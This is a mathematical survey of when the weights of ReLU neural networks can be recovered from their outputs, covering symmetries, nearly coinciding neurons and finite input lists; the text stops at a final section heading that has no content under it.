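# Identifying a ReLU network from its input-output behaviour, and what happens when its neurons nearly coincide

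## What it means to identify a ReLU network

An artificial neural network computes a function that takes in numbers and returns a number or a list of numbers. The function depends on the network's weights and biases, which are adjustable numbers set during training. Anyone who knows the weights and biases can compute the outputs. Identifying a network means doing the reverse, recovering the weights and biases from the outputs.

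Identifying a network has practical uses, some of which could harm its provider. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) note in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that providers may want to keep their networks' weights secret for security, privacy or intellectual property reasons, and that some algorithms can already recover weights from outputs in practice. Identifiability also matters to anyone who explains a network by describing its individual neurons, since a different set of neurons might have produced the same behaviour.

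Different weights can compute the same function. Often they differ only trivially, such as in the order of the neurons, but sometimes the difference is substantive. Identification is also difficult when two neurons do nearly the same thing. Replacing them with one neuron then hardly changes the outputs, so it is hard to tell from the outputs that there were two.

### A network with one hidden layer

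The simplest case has one layer of neurons between input and output. For an input x, a list of d numbers, the network computes

f(x) = Σ s_k σ(w_k·x + b_k) + c

where σ(z) = max(0, z) is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Each term of the sum is one hidden neuron. It multiplies the inputs by its input weights w_k, adds up the products and its bias b_k, applies σ, and multiplies the result by its output weight s_k. The network then adds the constant c.

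Take two inputs and two neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2σ(x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Neuron A, the first term, has input weights (1, 0), bias 0 and output weight 2. Neuron B has input weights (1, 1), bias −1 and output weight −1. At the input (2, 1), A contributes 4 and B contributes −2, so f is 2.

Neuron A switches on at the vertical line x₁ = 0, and neuron B at the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 1. These lines are the network's kinks, the sets of inputs where a neuron switches on or off and the slope of the function can jump. With three inputs a kink is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat surface one dimension lower than the input space. The two lines divide the plane into four regions, and in each f is given by a linear formula: 0 where both neurons are off, 2x₁ where only A is on, 1 − x₁ − x₂ where only B is on, and x₁ − x₂ + 1 where both are on.

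Across a kink, the gradient changes by the neuron's output weight s times its input weights w, which is (2, 0) for A and (−1, −1) for B. Someone who could inspect the whole graph of f would therefore find both kinks and read off the product s·w at each. They could not tell from the jump what s and w are separately, which turns out to be harmless. They also could not tell on which side of the kink the neuron is active, and this is sometimes a real ambiguity.

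### Trivial and hidden symmetries

The function stays the same if we reorder the neurons, or if we multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weight by the same number. For example, scaling neuron B by 4 gives −¼σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4). At the input (2, 1), the ReLU now returns 8 instead of 2, but the output weight is −¼ instead of −1, so the neuron still contributes −2. The factor must be positive because σ sends every negative number to zero. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists reordering as a symmetry of any network whose neurons all apply the same function, and positive scaling as a symmetry of networks that use ReLU or other homogeneous functions.

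These are the trivial symmetries. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) points out that an investigator can at best identify the weights up to them. Scaling leaves one number per neuron undetermined, so the network's behaviour can fix at most seven of the example's nine weights and biases, counting c.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a network identifiable if every network of the same architecture that computes the same function differs from it only by trivial symmetries. Any other change of weights that preserves the function is a hidden symmetry. One cause is a surplus neuron. A network is reducible if a network with fewer neurons computes exactly the same function, and irreducible otherwise. For example, splitting neuron A, 2σ(x₁), into ½σ(x₁) and 1½σ(x₁) gives a reducible three-neuron network.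 Its weights are not identifiable, because any other split of the 2 gives the same function.

Irreducible networks can have hidden symmetries too. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, give an example with a single input:

σ(−x) + σ(x − 1) = σ(x) + σ(1 − x) − 1

Both sides fall to zero at x = 0, stay there until x = 1 and then rise. A function with two kinks needs at least two neurons, so neither network has a redundant one. (Stock and Gribonval reserve the word "irreducible" for a different condition, which this example fails.) Yet each neuron on the left is active on the opposite side of its kink from its counterpart on the right. This is possible because σ(z) = σ(−z) + z, so reversing a neuron keeps its kink in place and adds a linear term. Here the two linear terms, −x and x − 1, add up to −1, which c absorbs. In the two-input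 example, the terms would be 2x₁ for neuron A and 1 − x₁ − x₂ for neuron B. Neither term is constant, nor is their sum, so that network is identifiable.

### From tanh to ReLU

Mathematicians first settled such questions for the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Sussmann proved in 1992 that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other (recounted in Farrugia-Roberts, 2023, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*). Sign flips replace the scaling found in ReLU networks. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a neuron's contribution stays the same when its input weights, bias and output weight all change sign.

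According to *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020), Fefferman's 1994 theorem was the first identification result for networks with several layers. It holds under conditions on the architecture and the weights. Fefferman extended the network's function to complex inputs, where tanh has singularities (points at which it blows up). *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) describes his central insight as the fact that the geometry of these singularities encodes the network's depth, layout and weights.

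That method does not work for ReLU, which is not analytic and so has no such extension. ReLU also satisfies more identities. Every symmetry of a tanh network acts within one pair of adjacent layers, but some symmetries of ReLU networks reach across several layers, as Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) explain in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*. In their first example, σ(1 − σ(1 − x)) and σ(x) − σ(x − 1) both give a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The first formula is a network with two hidden layers and the second is a network with one, so no rearrangement within a single layer can turn one into the other.

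Until recently, complete symmetry classifications required an analytic activation function. In *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, Ramakrishnan (2026) obtains one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer by using the point where ReLU is not differentiable.

### Three questions of rising difficulty

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues order the field's problems from weaker to stronger. Identifiability means that if two networks compute the same function, their weights agree up to the trivial symmetries. Inverse stability means that if the functions nearly agree, so do the weights. Recovery means that an algorithm can find the weights, possibly from noisy outputs, with a feasible number of inputs and amount of computing. A positive result for one problem does not imply a positive result for the harder ones. Researchers also study local versions, which compare a network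 only with others that have nearby weights. Stock and Gribonval's one-input example is locally but not globally identifiable.

Small changes of the weights make small changes in the function, at least on a bounded set of inputs. Inverse stability is the converse, and Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?*, state it as an inequality. Take a network with weights Γ and a function g that some network of the same size computes. Then some choice of weights Φ that computes g must satisfy

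‖Φ − Γ‖ ≤ C · ‖g − f_Γ‖^α

for fixed positive numbers C and α. The left side is the largest difference between corresponding weights, and the right side depends on the distance between the two functions.

If that distance is the largest gap between outputs, the inequality fails, and two nearly coincident neurons are enough to break it. Berner and colleagues use

g_k(x) = kσ(kx₁) − kσ(kx₁ − x₂/k²)

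For k = 10, the input weights are (10, 0) and (10, −0.01), the output weights are 10 and −10, and the kinks meet at an angle of about a thousandth of a radian. While both inputs stay between −1 and 1, the neurons nearly cancel, so the function never exceeds 0.1 in size. As k grows, g_k approaches the zero function, which the all-zero network computes, but its weights grow without limit. Rescaling cannot prevent this. The gradient jumps by k² at the first kink, and this jump is the product of the first neuron's input and output weights, so one of them must be at least k. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) had already shown the same kind of failure for any non-constant activation function with bounded steepness.

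The function g_k is small but steep. When k is 10, its slope is 100 in the thin wedge between its kinks, so g_k is far from zero under a distance that compares slopes as well as values. Berner and colleagues do prove inverse stability under such a distance for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, with C = 4 and α = ½. A slope gap of 0.0001 then guarantees weights within 0.04. The result requires that each neuron's input and output weights be of equal size and that no two neurons point in the same or exactly opposite directions.

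### Close neurons and collapsing

Two neurons are close if their kinks nearly coincide, as measured by the angle between their input weights and the offset between the kinks. Collapsing means replacing a group of close neurons with a single neuron while changing the function only slightly. For example, replacing 2σ(x) + 3σ(x + 0.01) with 5σ(x + 0.006) changes the output by at most 0.012. If some neurons in the group are active to the left of the shared kink and others to the right, the replacement may need two neurons, one active on each side.

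Some pairs of close neurons cannot be merged into one without substantially changing the function. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, discuss the pair n[σ(t + 1/n) − σ(t)], which rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1/n. However close the two kinks are, the function still rises by 1, and no single neuron reproduces that rise. This is a cancelling pair, meaning two close neurons with large output weights of opposite sign whose difference still affects the function. In the limit the rise becomes a jump, which no ReLU network can compute. Martinet and Bungert prove that jumps are the only obstacle of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. If networks of a fixed size converge to a function without jumps (technically, one with integrable first derivatives), each cluster of neurons whose kinks approach the same hyperplane reduces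 in the limit to at most one neuron plus a linear term. Their theorem describes only the limit, so the error from merging neurons that are merely close has to be calculated separately.

Function recovery means obtaining a network that computes nearly the same function, and parameter recovery means obtaining the original weights up to the trivial symmetries. An algorithm that collapses two close neurons into one may achieve function recovery without parameter recovery.

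Exactly reducible networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, and most theorems exclude them. Farrugia-Roberts suspects they still matter, because training does not choose weights at random and may favour economical solutions. Nearly reducible networks are not rare even by this measure, since they fill a region of positive volume around the exactly reducible ones.

In "neural collapse", the last-layer features of a classifier tend to gather around one point for each class late in training. Despite the name, it does not concern the merging of neurons.

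### What the investigator can see

Most theorems on identifiability assume that the investigator knows the function at every input, or at least on an open set of inputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues call full knowledge of the function impossible in practice, and even restricting the inputs to a bounded range can change whether the weights are identifiable. Stock and Gribonval show that the weights of the absolute value, σ(x) + σ(−x), are identifiable from its values on the entire line, but not from its values on any bounded part of it. For instance, the network 2σ(x) − σ(x + 2) + 2 gives the same outputs between −1 and 1, and differs only below −2.

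An investigator with query access chooses each input and can use earlier outputs to decide the next one. Attacks that reconstruct deep ReLU networks work this way. With random samples, the inputs are drawn from a distribution the investigator doesn't control. Researchers often create this situation by training one network, the student, to match the outputs of a known network, the teacher, on random inputs. If the sample identifies the teacher, any student of the same architecture that fits the sample perfectly is the same as the teacher up to trivial symmetries.

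The investigator may also have only a fixed list of inputs and their outputs. For one hidden layer with n neurons, Stock and Gribonval prove that some list of at most (d + 1)(n + 1) inputs fixes the weights locally, provided that no two neurons share a kink and every neuron has non-zero input and output weights. In the two-neuron example in the plane, this bound is nine inputs. A suitable list may depend on the weights, which the investigator does not yet know. For any given list, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for local identifiability, and a computer can check both from the rank of a matrix.

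An investigator learns least from class labels, which show only whether f is positive or negative. Doubling every output weight and c doubles f without changing any label, so labels alone never determine the overall scale. A kink can be detected from the labels only where it meets the boundary between the classes.

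## What the exact function fixes in a network with one hidden layer

Mathematicians have fully worked out what knowing f exactly at every input determines about a network with one hidden layer. This knowledge fixes the position of every kink in the function and the size of the change in slope there. It can leave open the side on which each neuron is active, but only if the weights happen to satisfy an exact relation.

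### The jump across a kink

The gradient of f jumps by s·w across a neuron's kink because that neuron contributes s·w to the gradient on its active side and zero on the other, while the remaining neurons contribute the same amount on both sides.

*On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) describes the jump without reference to the active side. For each hyperplane, Dereich and Kassing choose a unit vector p perpendicular to it and call the side p points to positive. They define the size of the jump as Δ = s‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The gradient on the positive side minus the gradient on the negative side equals Δp, whichever side the neuron is active on.

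For example, 2σ(x₁) has slope 0 to the left of the line x₁ = 0 and slope 2 to the right. Its mirror image 2σ(−x₁) has slope −2 to the left and 0 to the right. In both cases the slope rises by 2 from left to right, so the jump gives the product s·w only up to sign. It also gives the sign of s, because the graph bends upwards if s is positive and downwards if s is negative.

Dereich and Kassing prove that any non-linear function f of this kind has exactly one expression of the form

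f(x) = Σ Δ_i σ(p_i·x − t_i) + u·x + v

in which the hyperplanes p_i·x = t_i are all different and no Δ_i is zero. The proof reads the expression off the graph. The points where f has no gradient make up the hyperplanes, the jumps give the Δ_i, and the value and gradient of f at one more point give u and v. If several neurons share a hyperplane, only the sum of their jumps appears in f. That sum can be zero, as in σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, where two neurons together produce no kink at all.

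Each neuron's kink is a whole hyperplane, so the gradient jumps by the same amount everywhere along it. Some piecewise linear functions don't have this property, and no network with one hidden layer can compute them, however many neurons it has. Dereich and Kassing give an example with two inputs, whose gradient jumps by (0, −1) across the left half of the horizontal axis and by (0, 1) across the right half. Three of its kinks meet at the origin. Dereich and Kassing also prove that a network with one hidden layer and n + 2 neurons can compute any continuous piecewise linear function of two inputs with n kinks, provided no more than two kinks meet at any point.

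### Neurons that can face either way

Because σ(z) = σ(−z) + z, reversing a neuron keeps its kink and its jump but leaves over the linear term s(w·x + b). Several neurons can reverse together without changing the function if their linear terms add up to a constant, which c absorbs. This happens in

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) = σ(−x₁) + σ(−x₂) + σ(x₁ + x₂)

The three linear terms are x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, which add up to zero. At the input (2, 1), the first two neurons on the left contribute 2 and 1, while the third neuron on the right contributes 3. At (−2, −1), the third neuron on the left contributes 3, while the first two on the right contribute 2 and 1. No neuron on the left is a rescaled copy of one on the right, so the two networks compute the same function with no neurons in common. An explanation of this function in terms of a neuron for positive x₁ and a neuron for positive x₂ therefore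 applies to only one of the two networks.

In general, let K be the set of neurons to reverse. The function survives if

Σ s_k·w_k = 0, summed over the neurons in K,

and c increases by the sum of s_k·b_k over the same neurons. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu showed in 2020 that two networks with the same function must be related in this way, apart from the trivial symmetries. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, restate the theorem and add that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. It applies to irreducible networks in which no two neurons share a kink. Such a network is identifiable exactly when no non-empty subset of the vectors s_k·w_k sums to zero.

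When the condition fails, the number of alternatives can be large. For example, suppose a network has ten neurons on a single input, with ten different kinks, and s·w is 1 for five of the neurons and −1 for the other five. The values of s·w in a subset sum to zero exactly when the subset contains equally many 1s and −1s. There are 252 such subsets, counting the empty one, so there are 252 networks that compute the same function and differ by more than trivial symmetries.

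The biases do not enter the condition, so it makes no difference whether the kinks meet. Ramakrishnan gives a version of the three-neuron example in which the kinks form a triangle:

σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6 = σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

The linear terms here add up to −4, which is why the constants differ. Ramakrishnan presents this as a counterexample to a 2023 lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick. Under that lemma, networks that compute the same function can differ only by reordering and scaling if their kinks satisfy certain conditions on how they intersect. The kinks in the example satisfy those conditions. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether the conditions at least guarantee local identifiability.

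A slight change to the weights usually destroys an exact cancellation. If 1.01σ(x₁) replaces σ(x₁) in the first three-neuron network, the network becomes identifiable. But reversing all three neurons now changes the output by only 0.01x₁. For inputs between −1 and 1, the original and reversed networks therefore differ by at most 0.01, even though they have no neuron in common. So an investigator who measures the outputs slightly inaccurately could find every kink of an identifiable network and still get the direction of every neuron wrong.

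A tanh neuron can be reversed on its own, because the sign flip leaves no linear term to cancel. According to Zhang and Bölcskei, the identity behind these flips, tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), generates all the symmetries of tanh networks of any architecture.

### When two neurons are exactly one

Two neurons merge without any change in the function if the input weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. If (w₁, b₁) = λ(w₂, b₂) with λ > 0, then

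s₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + s₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) = (λs₁ + s₂)σ(w₂·x + b₂)

For instance, 3σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 7σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Apart from neurons that contribute nothing or only a constant, one neuron can replace two only if their kinks coincide and they face the same way. If the kinks differ, even slightly, the function has both, and a single neuron can produce only one. Merging such neurons is therefore never exact, and the error it introduces has to be calculated separately. If the kinks coincide but the neurons face opposite ways, their sum slopes on both sides of the kink, whereas a single neuron is flat on one side. The simplest example is the absolute value, σ(x) + σ(−x), which has one kink but needs two neurons.

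I will call two neurons that share a kink and face opposite ways a facing pair.

A facing pair can be merged into a single neuron only if the rest of the network can absorb the linear term that the merger leaves behind.

### How many neurons a function needs

Dereich and Kassing prove that the smallest network for a function with n kinks has n, n + 1 or n + 2 neurons. It needs at least n, one for each kink, and any extra neurons supply the linear term that those n leave over. Each of the n neurons can face either way, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements, each with its own linear remainder.

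If some arrangement leaves only a constant remainder, n neurons are enough. If some arrangement leaves a remainder that varies only in the direction perpendicular to one of the kinks, one extra neuron is enough, placed on that kink and facing the opposite way from the neuron already there. Otherwise the function needs two extra neurons, which face opposite ways and together produce the linear term without adding a kink.

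All three outcomes occur with a single kink. The function σ(x₁) needs one neuron, and |x₁| needs two. Because x₂ varies only along the kink, σ(x₁) + x₂ needs three, for example σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂). With only one input, all directions are parallel, so n + 2 neurons are never necessary.

Functions that need extra neurons often have many smallest networks. With one input, n kinks and n + 1 neurons, the facing pair can sit on any of the kinks and each of the other n − 1 neurons can face either way. That makes n·2ⁿ⁻¹ networks, or twelve for three kinks. When a function needs n + 2 neurons, there are infinitely many, since

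σ(x₂ − r) − σ(r − x₂) + r = x₂

for every number r. The pair can slide to any position without changing the function. The network is irreducible, and yet its outputs contain no information about where two of its neurons switch on.

Xia and Xu start from a given network and ask whether it has a neuron too many. They first remove neurons that contribute only a constant and merge those that are positive multiples of each other. For tanh, the corresponding clean-up always produces an irreducible network. For ReLU it may not, and Xia and Xu prove that the cleaned-up network is reducible in exactly these cases:

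- It has one facing pair, and the vector s·w of one member of the pair, added to the vectors of some of the unpaired neurons, gives zero.
- It has two facing pairs, and the vectors of one member from each pair, added to those of some or none of the unpaired neurons, give zero or a multiple of the input weights of some neuron in the network.
- It has three or more facing pairs.

A network without facing pairs is therefore irreducible once it has been through the clean-up.

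The conditions come from counting neurons. Reversing one member of a facing pair lets it merge with its partner, which removes one neuron but leaves a linear term. As in Dereich and Kassing's count, absorbing that term takes zero, one or two extra neurons. With one pair, the network gets smaller only if the term needs no extra neurons. With two pairs, it also gets smaller if the term needs one. With three pairs, it always gets smaller, because the term never needs more than two.

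Take |x| − σ(x − 1), which has three neurons: the facing pair σ(x) and σ(−x), and an unpaired neuron. The vector of σ(x) is 1 and that of −σ(x − 1) is −1, so they add up to zero. Reversing both neurons gives

|x| − σ(x − 1) = 2σ(−x) − σ(1 − x) + 1

which has two neurons, although no two of the original three could merge on their own.

The theorem also needs every facing pair to produce a kink, an assumption Xia and Xu do not state. Their introductory example shows why. With input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is the network σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂), which computes x₁ + x₂. Two neurons are enough to compute this function, but none of the listed conditions holds, because the vectors to be added, (1, 0) and (0, 1), sum to (1, 1), which is not a multiple of any neuron's input weights. Merging a pair that has no kink saves two neurons, and the counting above does not allow for this.

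### A classification for every network with one hidden layer

Ramakrishnan's classification includes reducible networks and networks with facing pairs, both of which the theorem about subsets that sum to zero leaves out. It compares two networks by subtracting one from the other, which gives a larger network that computes the zero function exactly when the two networks compute the same function.

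Next, we clean up the larger network by deleting neurons with zero output weight, moving constant contributions into c, and merging neurons whose pre-activations are positive multiples of each other. If no neurons remain and the constants cancel, these operations and the trivial symmetries turn one network into the other. Any remaining neuron has a kink along a hyperplane, which must be cancelled because the larger network computes the zero function. Only a neuron with the same hyperplane can cancel it, and after the clean-up that neuron must be active on the opposite side. The remaining neurons therefore form pairs σ(z) − σ(−z), each equal to the linear term z, and these terms and the constant must sum to zero.

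The identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z is therefore the only source of hidden symmetries beyond the clean-up operations. If the two networks have several outputs, they must satisfy the criterion for each output separately. Ramakrishnan also provides a short program that computes the cleaned-up form.

The same analysis shows that networks with hidden symmetries occupy zero volume in weight space, because each satisfies at least one of a finite list of polynomial equations in the weights. To prove this, Ramakrishnan uses a test that is stricter than necessary. It requires every combination of the vectors s_k·w_k with coefficients 0, 1 and −1 to be nonzero, unless all the coefficients are zero. The network σ(x) + σ(x − 1) fails this test because 1 − 1 = 0, but it is still identifiable because its non-empty subsets sum to 1, 1 and 2, none of which is zero.

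### Restricting the inputs to a bounded region

So far we have assumed that f is known everywhere. Stock and Gribonval give a sufficient condition for identifying the network from f on a bounded region of inputs. No two neurons may be "twins", meaning that they share a kink, and the network must be irreducible in their sense, which excludes reversals like those above.

We can see why this works by counting neurons. Suppose the region consists of small balls, one around a point on each kink. Another network with the same number of neurons that matches f on this region must reproduce every kink, which takes all its neurons. Each of its neurons therefore has the same kink and jump as one of the original neurons. The gradient inside any one ball then determines the directions, because reversing a set of neurons would add a linear term to f.

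The argument fails for twins because one neuron can produce their shared kink, which frees the other to be placed elsewhere. A facing pair s₁σ(z) + s₂σ(−z) equals (s₁ + s₂)σ(z) − s₂z. On a bounded region, the freed neuron can supply the term −s₂z if its kink lies outside the region and it is active throughout, since it is then linear there. The function's values on the region do not determine where outside it that kink lies, which is why the absolute value is identifiable from the whole line but not from any bounded part of it.

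### Finite lists of inputs

Whether finitely many inputs are enough to identify a network depends on whether they are chosen before or after the network is known. Xia and Xu prove that no finite list chosen in advance works for all networks. For any finite list of inputs in two or more dimensions, and any number of neurons m ≥ 2, there are two irreducible networks with m neurons that agree on the whole list but compute different functions.

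Their proof uses close neurons. Choose a hyperplane that misses every input on the list, and place two neurons on it, tilted slightly in opposite directions. In the plane this could be

σ(x₁ + εx₂) + σ(x₁ − εx₂)

where ε is the tilt. Suppose that every listed input has x₁ at least 0.1 away from zero and x₂ between −1 and 1. For any ε below 0.1, both neurons are then on at the listed inputs with positive x₁, where they add up to 2x₁, and both are off at the others. The tilt cancels out. Networks with ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.05 agree on the whole list, and so does the single neuron 2σ(x₁). They differ only near the thin wedges between the kinks. At (0, 1), for example, the outputs are 0.01, 0.05 and 0. A longer list only forces a smaller tilt. If m is greater than 2, both networks contain the same m − 2 further neurons.

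Xia and Xu's wedge can lie in the middle of the data, so an investigator cannot exclude it by assuming that all kinks pass through the region of interest. That assumption would exclude the example in a quicker proof of the theorem, which would use two neurons that switch on beyond all the listed inputs.

For tanh and the logistic sigmoid, unlike ReLU, Xia and Xu construct one finite list of inputs that separates all irreducible networks with m neurons. The list has (C(4m, 2)·(d − 1) + 1)·2²ᵐ inputs, where C(4m, 2) is the number of pairs among 4m objects. For two neurons and two-dimensional inputs, that makes 464. In a ReLU network, the effect of a weight change can be confined to a wedge between the listed inputs, which cannot happen in a smooth network.

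If the inputs can be chosen after the network is given, a finite list of them is enough to determine the function for ReLU as well. For an irreducible network with m neurons and m different kinks, Xia and Xu construct a list of (2m + 2)·m·d inputs such that every irreducible network with m neurons that agrees with the given network on the list computes the same function.

The construction begins with m·d straight lines in general position, each of which crosses all m kinks at different points. Along such a line, f has m bends and m + 1 straight pieces, and the list contains two inputs from each piece. The points on the graph of f at two inputs from one piece and the nearest input from the next are not collinear, so a rival network that fits them must bend somewhere among them. A rival has at most m bends on the line, and fitting all the listed points takes all m, so it agrees with f along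 the entire line.

The lines then determine the kinks. Each kink meets every line once, so it contains m·d of the crossing points. No other hyperplane contains that many, because any m·d crossing points include at least d from a single kink, by the pigeonhole principle, and the lines are chosen so that any d crossing points on a kink determine that kink. The rival network therefore has the same kinks. Comparing slopes along the lines shows that it also has the same jumps and that any reversed neurons satisfy the zero-sum condition. The list fixes the function, and it fixes the weights up to the trivial symmetries if no subset of the vectors s_k·w_k sums to zero.

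For two neurons and two inputs, the list has 24 entries. Stock and Gribonval's bound is nine, but it excludes only other networks with nearby weights. For 100 neurons and 784 inputs, the list has about 15.8 million entries and the bound is 79,285. Xia and Xu do not claim that their number is the smallest possible.

An investigator who does not know the kinks cannot draw up this list, because its entries have to fall on the right pieces of each line. But the investigator can still use the theorem to check a candidate network with m neurons and m different kinks, by building the list from the candidate and querying the unknown network at those inputs. If the unknown network is also irreducible with m neurons and its outputs all match the candidate's exactly, the two networks compute the same function. To find a candidate, the investigator has to search for the kinks.

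## What changes with more than one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the networks that have hidden symmetries occupy zero volume in weight space. With a second hidden layer, they occupy positive volume, because some hidden symmetries persist when all the weights change slightly. A network with random weights therefore has a real chance of having them. But depth also provides new information about the weights between the layers, because the kinks of deeper neurons bend in ways that depend on those weights.

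### Kinks that bend

A neuron in the second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first layer, not the inputs themselves. Take two inputs, the first-layer neurons σ(x₁) and σ(x₂), and the second-layer neuron

σ(σ(x₁) + 2σ(x₂) − 1)

Its kink is the set of inputs where σ(x₁) + 2σ(x₂) = 1. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, this is the slanted line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, which runs from (1, 0) to (0, ½). Below the horizontal axis, σ(x₂) is zero, so the kink follows the vertical line x₁ = 1. Left of the vertical axis, σ(x₁) is zero, so the kink follows the horizontal line x₂ = ½. It therefore bends at (1, 0) and (0, ½), where it crosses the first-layer kinks.

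*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that, for all networks outside a set of zero volume, a neuron's kink bends exactly where it crosses the kink of a neuron in an earlier layer. So where two kinks cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. The theorem assumes that the function's linear formula changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. This fails, for example, where an entire later layer is off, because changes in the earlier layers then don't reach the output.

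The bends also determine the weights between layers. At (1, 0), the vector perpendicular to the kink turns from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The difference is (0, 2) = 2 · (0, 1), where 2 is the second-layer neuron's weight on σ(x₂) and (0, 1) is the vector of input weights of that first-layer neuron. If the weight between the two neurons were zero, the kink would not bend there. By Rolnick and Körding's second theorem, the kinks determine the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to the trivial symmetries, provided that the kinks of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. If two kinks never cross, there is no bend from which to calculate the weight between their neurons.

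The zero-volume exceptions involve exact coincidences. Grillo and Montúfar give the example min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), whose kinks are three rays that meet at (1, 0). They give three networks with two hidden layers that compute this function, and in each network a different ray comes from the first layer.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares a network only with others that meet the same conditions. As Grillo and Montúfar point out, it doesn't rule out a network that violates them but computes the same function. Even among networks that meet the conditions, some neurons in the last hidden layer can occasionally reverse together, as in a network with one hidden layer.

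### Weights that have no effect

A ReLU never returns a negative number, so the signs of a second-layer neuron's weights can settle what it does at every input. If we make both weights in the example negative, we get

σ(−σ(x₁) − 2σ(x₂) − 1)

The expression inside the outer σ is never above −1, so the neuron is dead, meaning it is off for every input. Its input weights and bias can all change a little without switching it on, and its output weight can be any number.

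If the weights and the bias are all positive, as in

σ(σ(x₁) + 2σ(x₂) + 1)

the neuron is on everywhere and the outer σ does nothing. Raising its bias from 1 to 2 adds a constant to the network's output, and c can absorb it. The bias is therefore not identifiable. Always-on neurons are also an obstacle in practice for attacks on trained networks.

Neither case depends on a coincidence, since any small change to the weights leaves the signs the same. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes dead neurons and three other ways hidden symmetries arise.

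Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be on at the same input, in which case the weight between them has no effect. With a single input x, an example is the second-layer neuron

σ(σ(−x) − σ(x − 1) − 1)

The second-layer neuron is on only when x is below −1, where σ(x − 1) is zero, so changing the weight on σ(x − 1) from −1 to −5 does not change the function.

The outputs of a layer may also lie on a flat surface wherever a neuron in the next layer is on. For instance, σ(σ(x) + σ(x + 1) − 3) is on only when x is above 1, where σ(x + 1) = σ(x) + 1. We can therefore shift weight from one input to the other and adjust the bias to compensate. The weights (1.5, 0.5) with bias −2.5 give the same output as (1, 1) with bias −3.

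Finally, a later layer can flatten a kink that an earlier layer produces. If all the later neurons are off near the kink, the output doesn't depend on the kink's exact position.

### Functional dimension

Grigsby and colleagues used the functional dimension to measure how common such symmetries are. The functional dimension is the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the function. To calculate it, one chooses a list of inputs and finds how fast the output at each input changes with each weight and bias. These rates form a matrix, and the functional dimension is the highest rank that any list of inputs gives. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues used the same idea in their rank tests for a fixed list of inputs, which also apply to deep networks.

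Because of the scaling symmetry, the functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. A 2-3-1 network, with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, has six input weights, three biases, three output weights and the constant c. These total 13, so its functional dimension is at most 13 − 3 = 10.

Hidden symmetries can reduce an individual network's functional dimension below the maximum. Suppose the second-layer neuron in our example is the only one in its layer and feeds a single output. The network has 11 weights and biases and three hidden neurons, so the maximum is 8. If the second-layer neuron is always on, the functional dimension is 7, because its bias and c both affect only the same constant term in the output. If the neuron is dead, the functional dimension is 1, because only c affects the output.

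Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures, with as many inputs as neurons in each hidden layer. They initialised the weights in the usual way and drew the biases with a very small variance. With three hidden layers, 25 per cent of the networks reached the maximum at width 5, 48 per cent at width 10 and 66 per cent at width 15. With five hidden layers, only 1, 3 and 5 per cent did.

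These figures are only an indirect guide to the share of networks that are identifiable. A finite list of inputs can miss a small region where some weight matters, so the true shares may be higher, although Grigsby and colleagues report that their conclusions did not depend on the number of inputs. But a network can reach the maximum and still have a symmetry that jumps from one set of weights to another, such as a reversal, because the functional dimension reflects only symmetries that move the weights continuously. The figures also come from untrained networks.

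Grigsby and colleagues suggest that in deeper networks, neurons are more likely to be dead or later layers are more likely to flatten earlier kinks. They also suggest that with more inputs, kinks in adjacent layers are more likely to cross. This fits a second experiment, in which the share at the maximum fell slightly as they widened only the hidden layers and kept the number of inputs at five.

They do not explain why, in architectures where many networks reached the maximum, the others tended to fall short by multiples of the width. They expected a dead neuron to cause a shortfall of twice the width, because it has that many incoming and outgoing weights. But their networks had one output, so a dead neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight and causes a shortfall of the width plus one. This may account for part of the pattern.

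### Which architectures have identifiable networks

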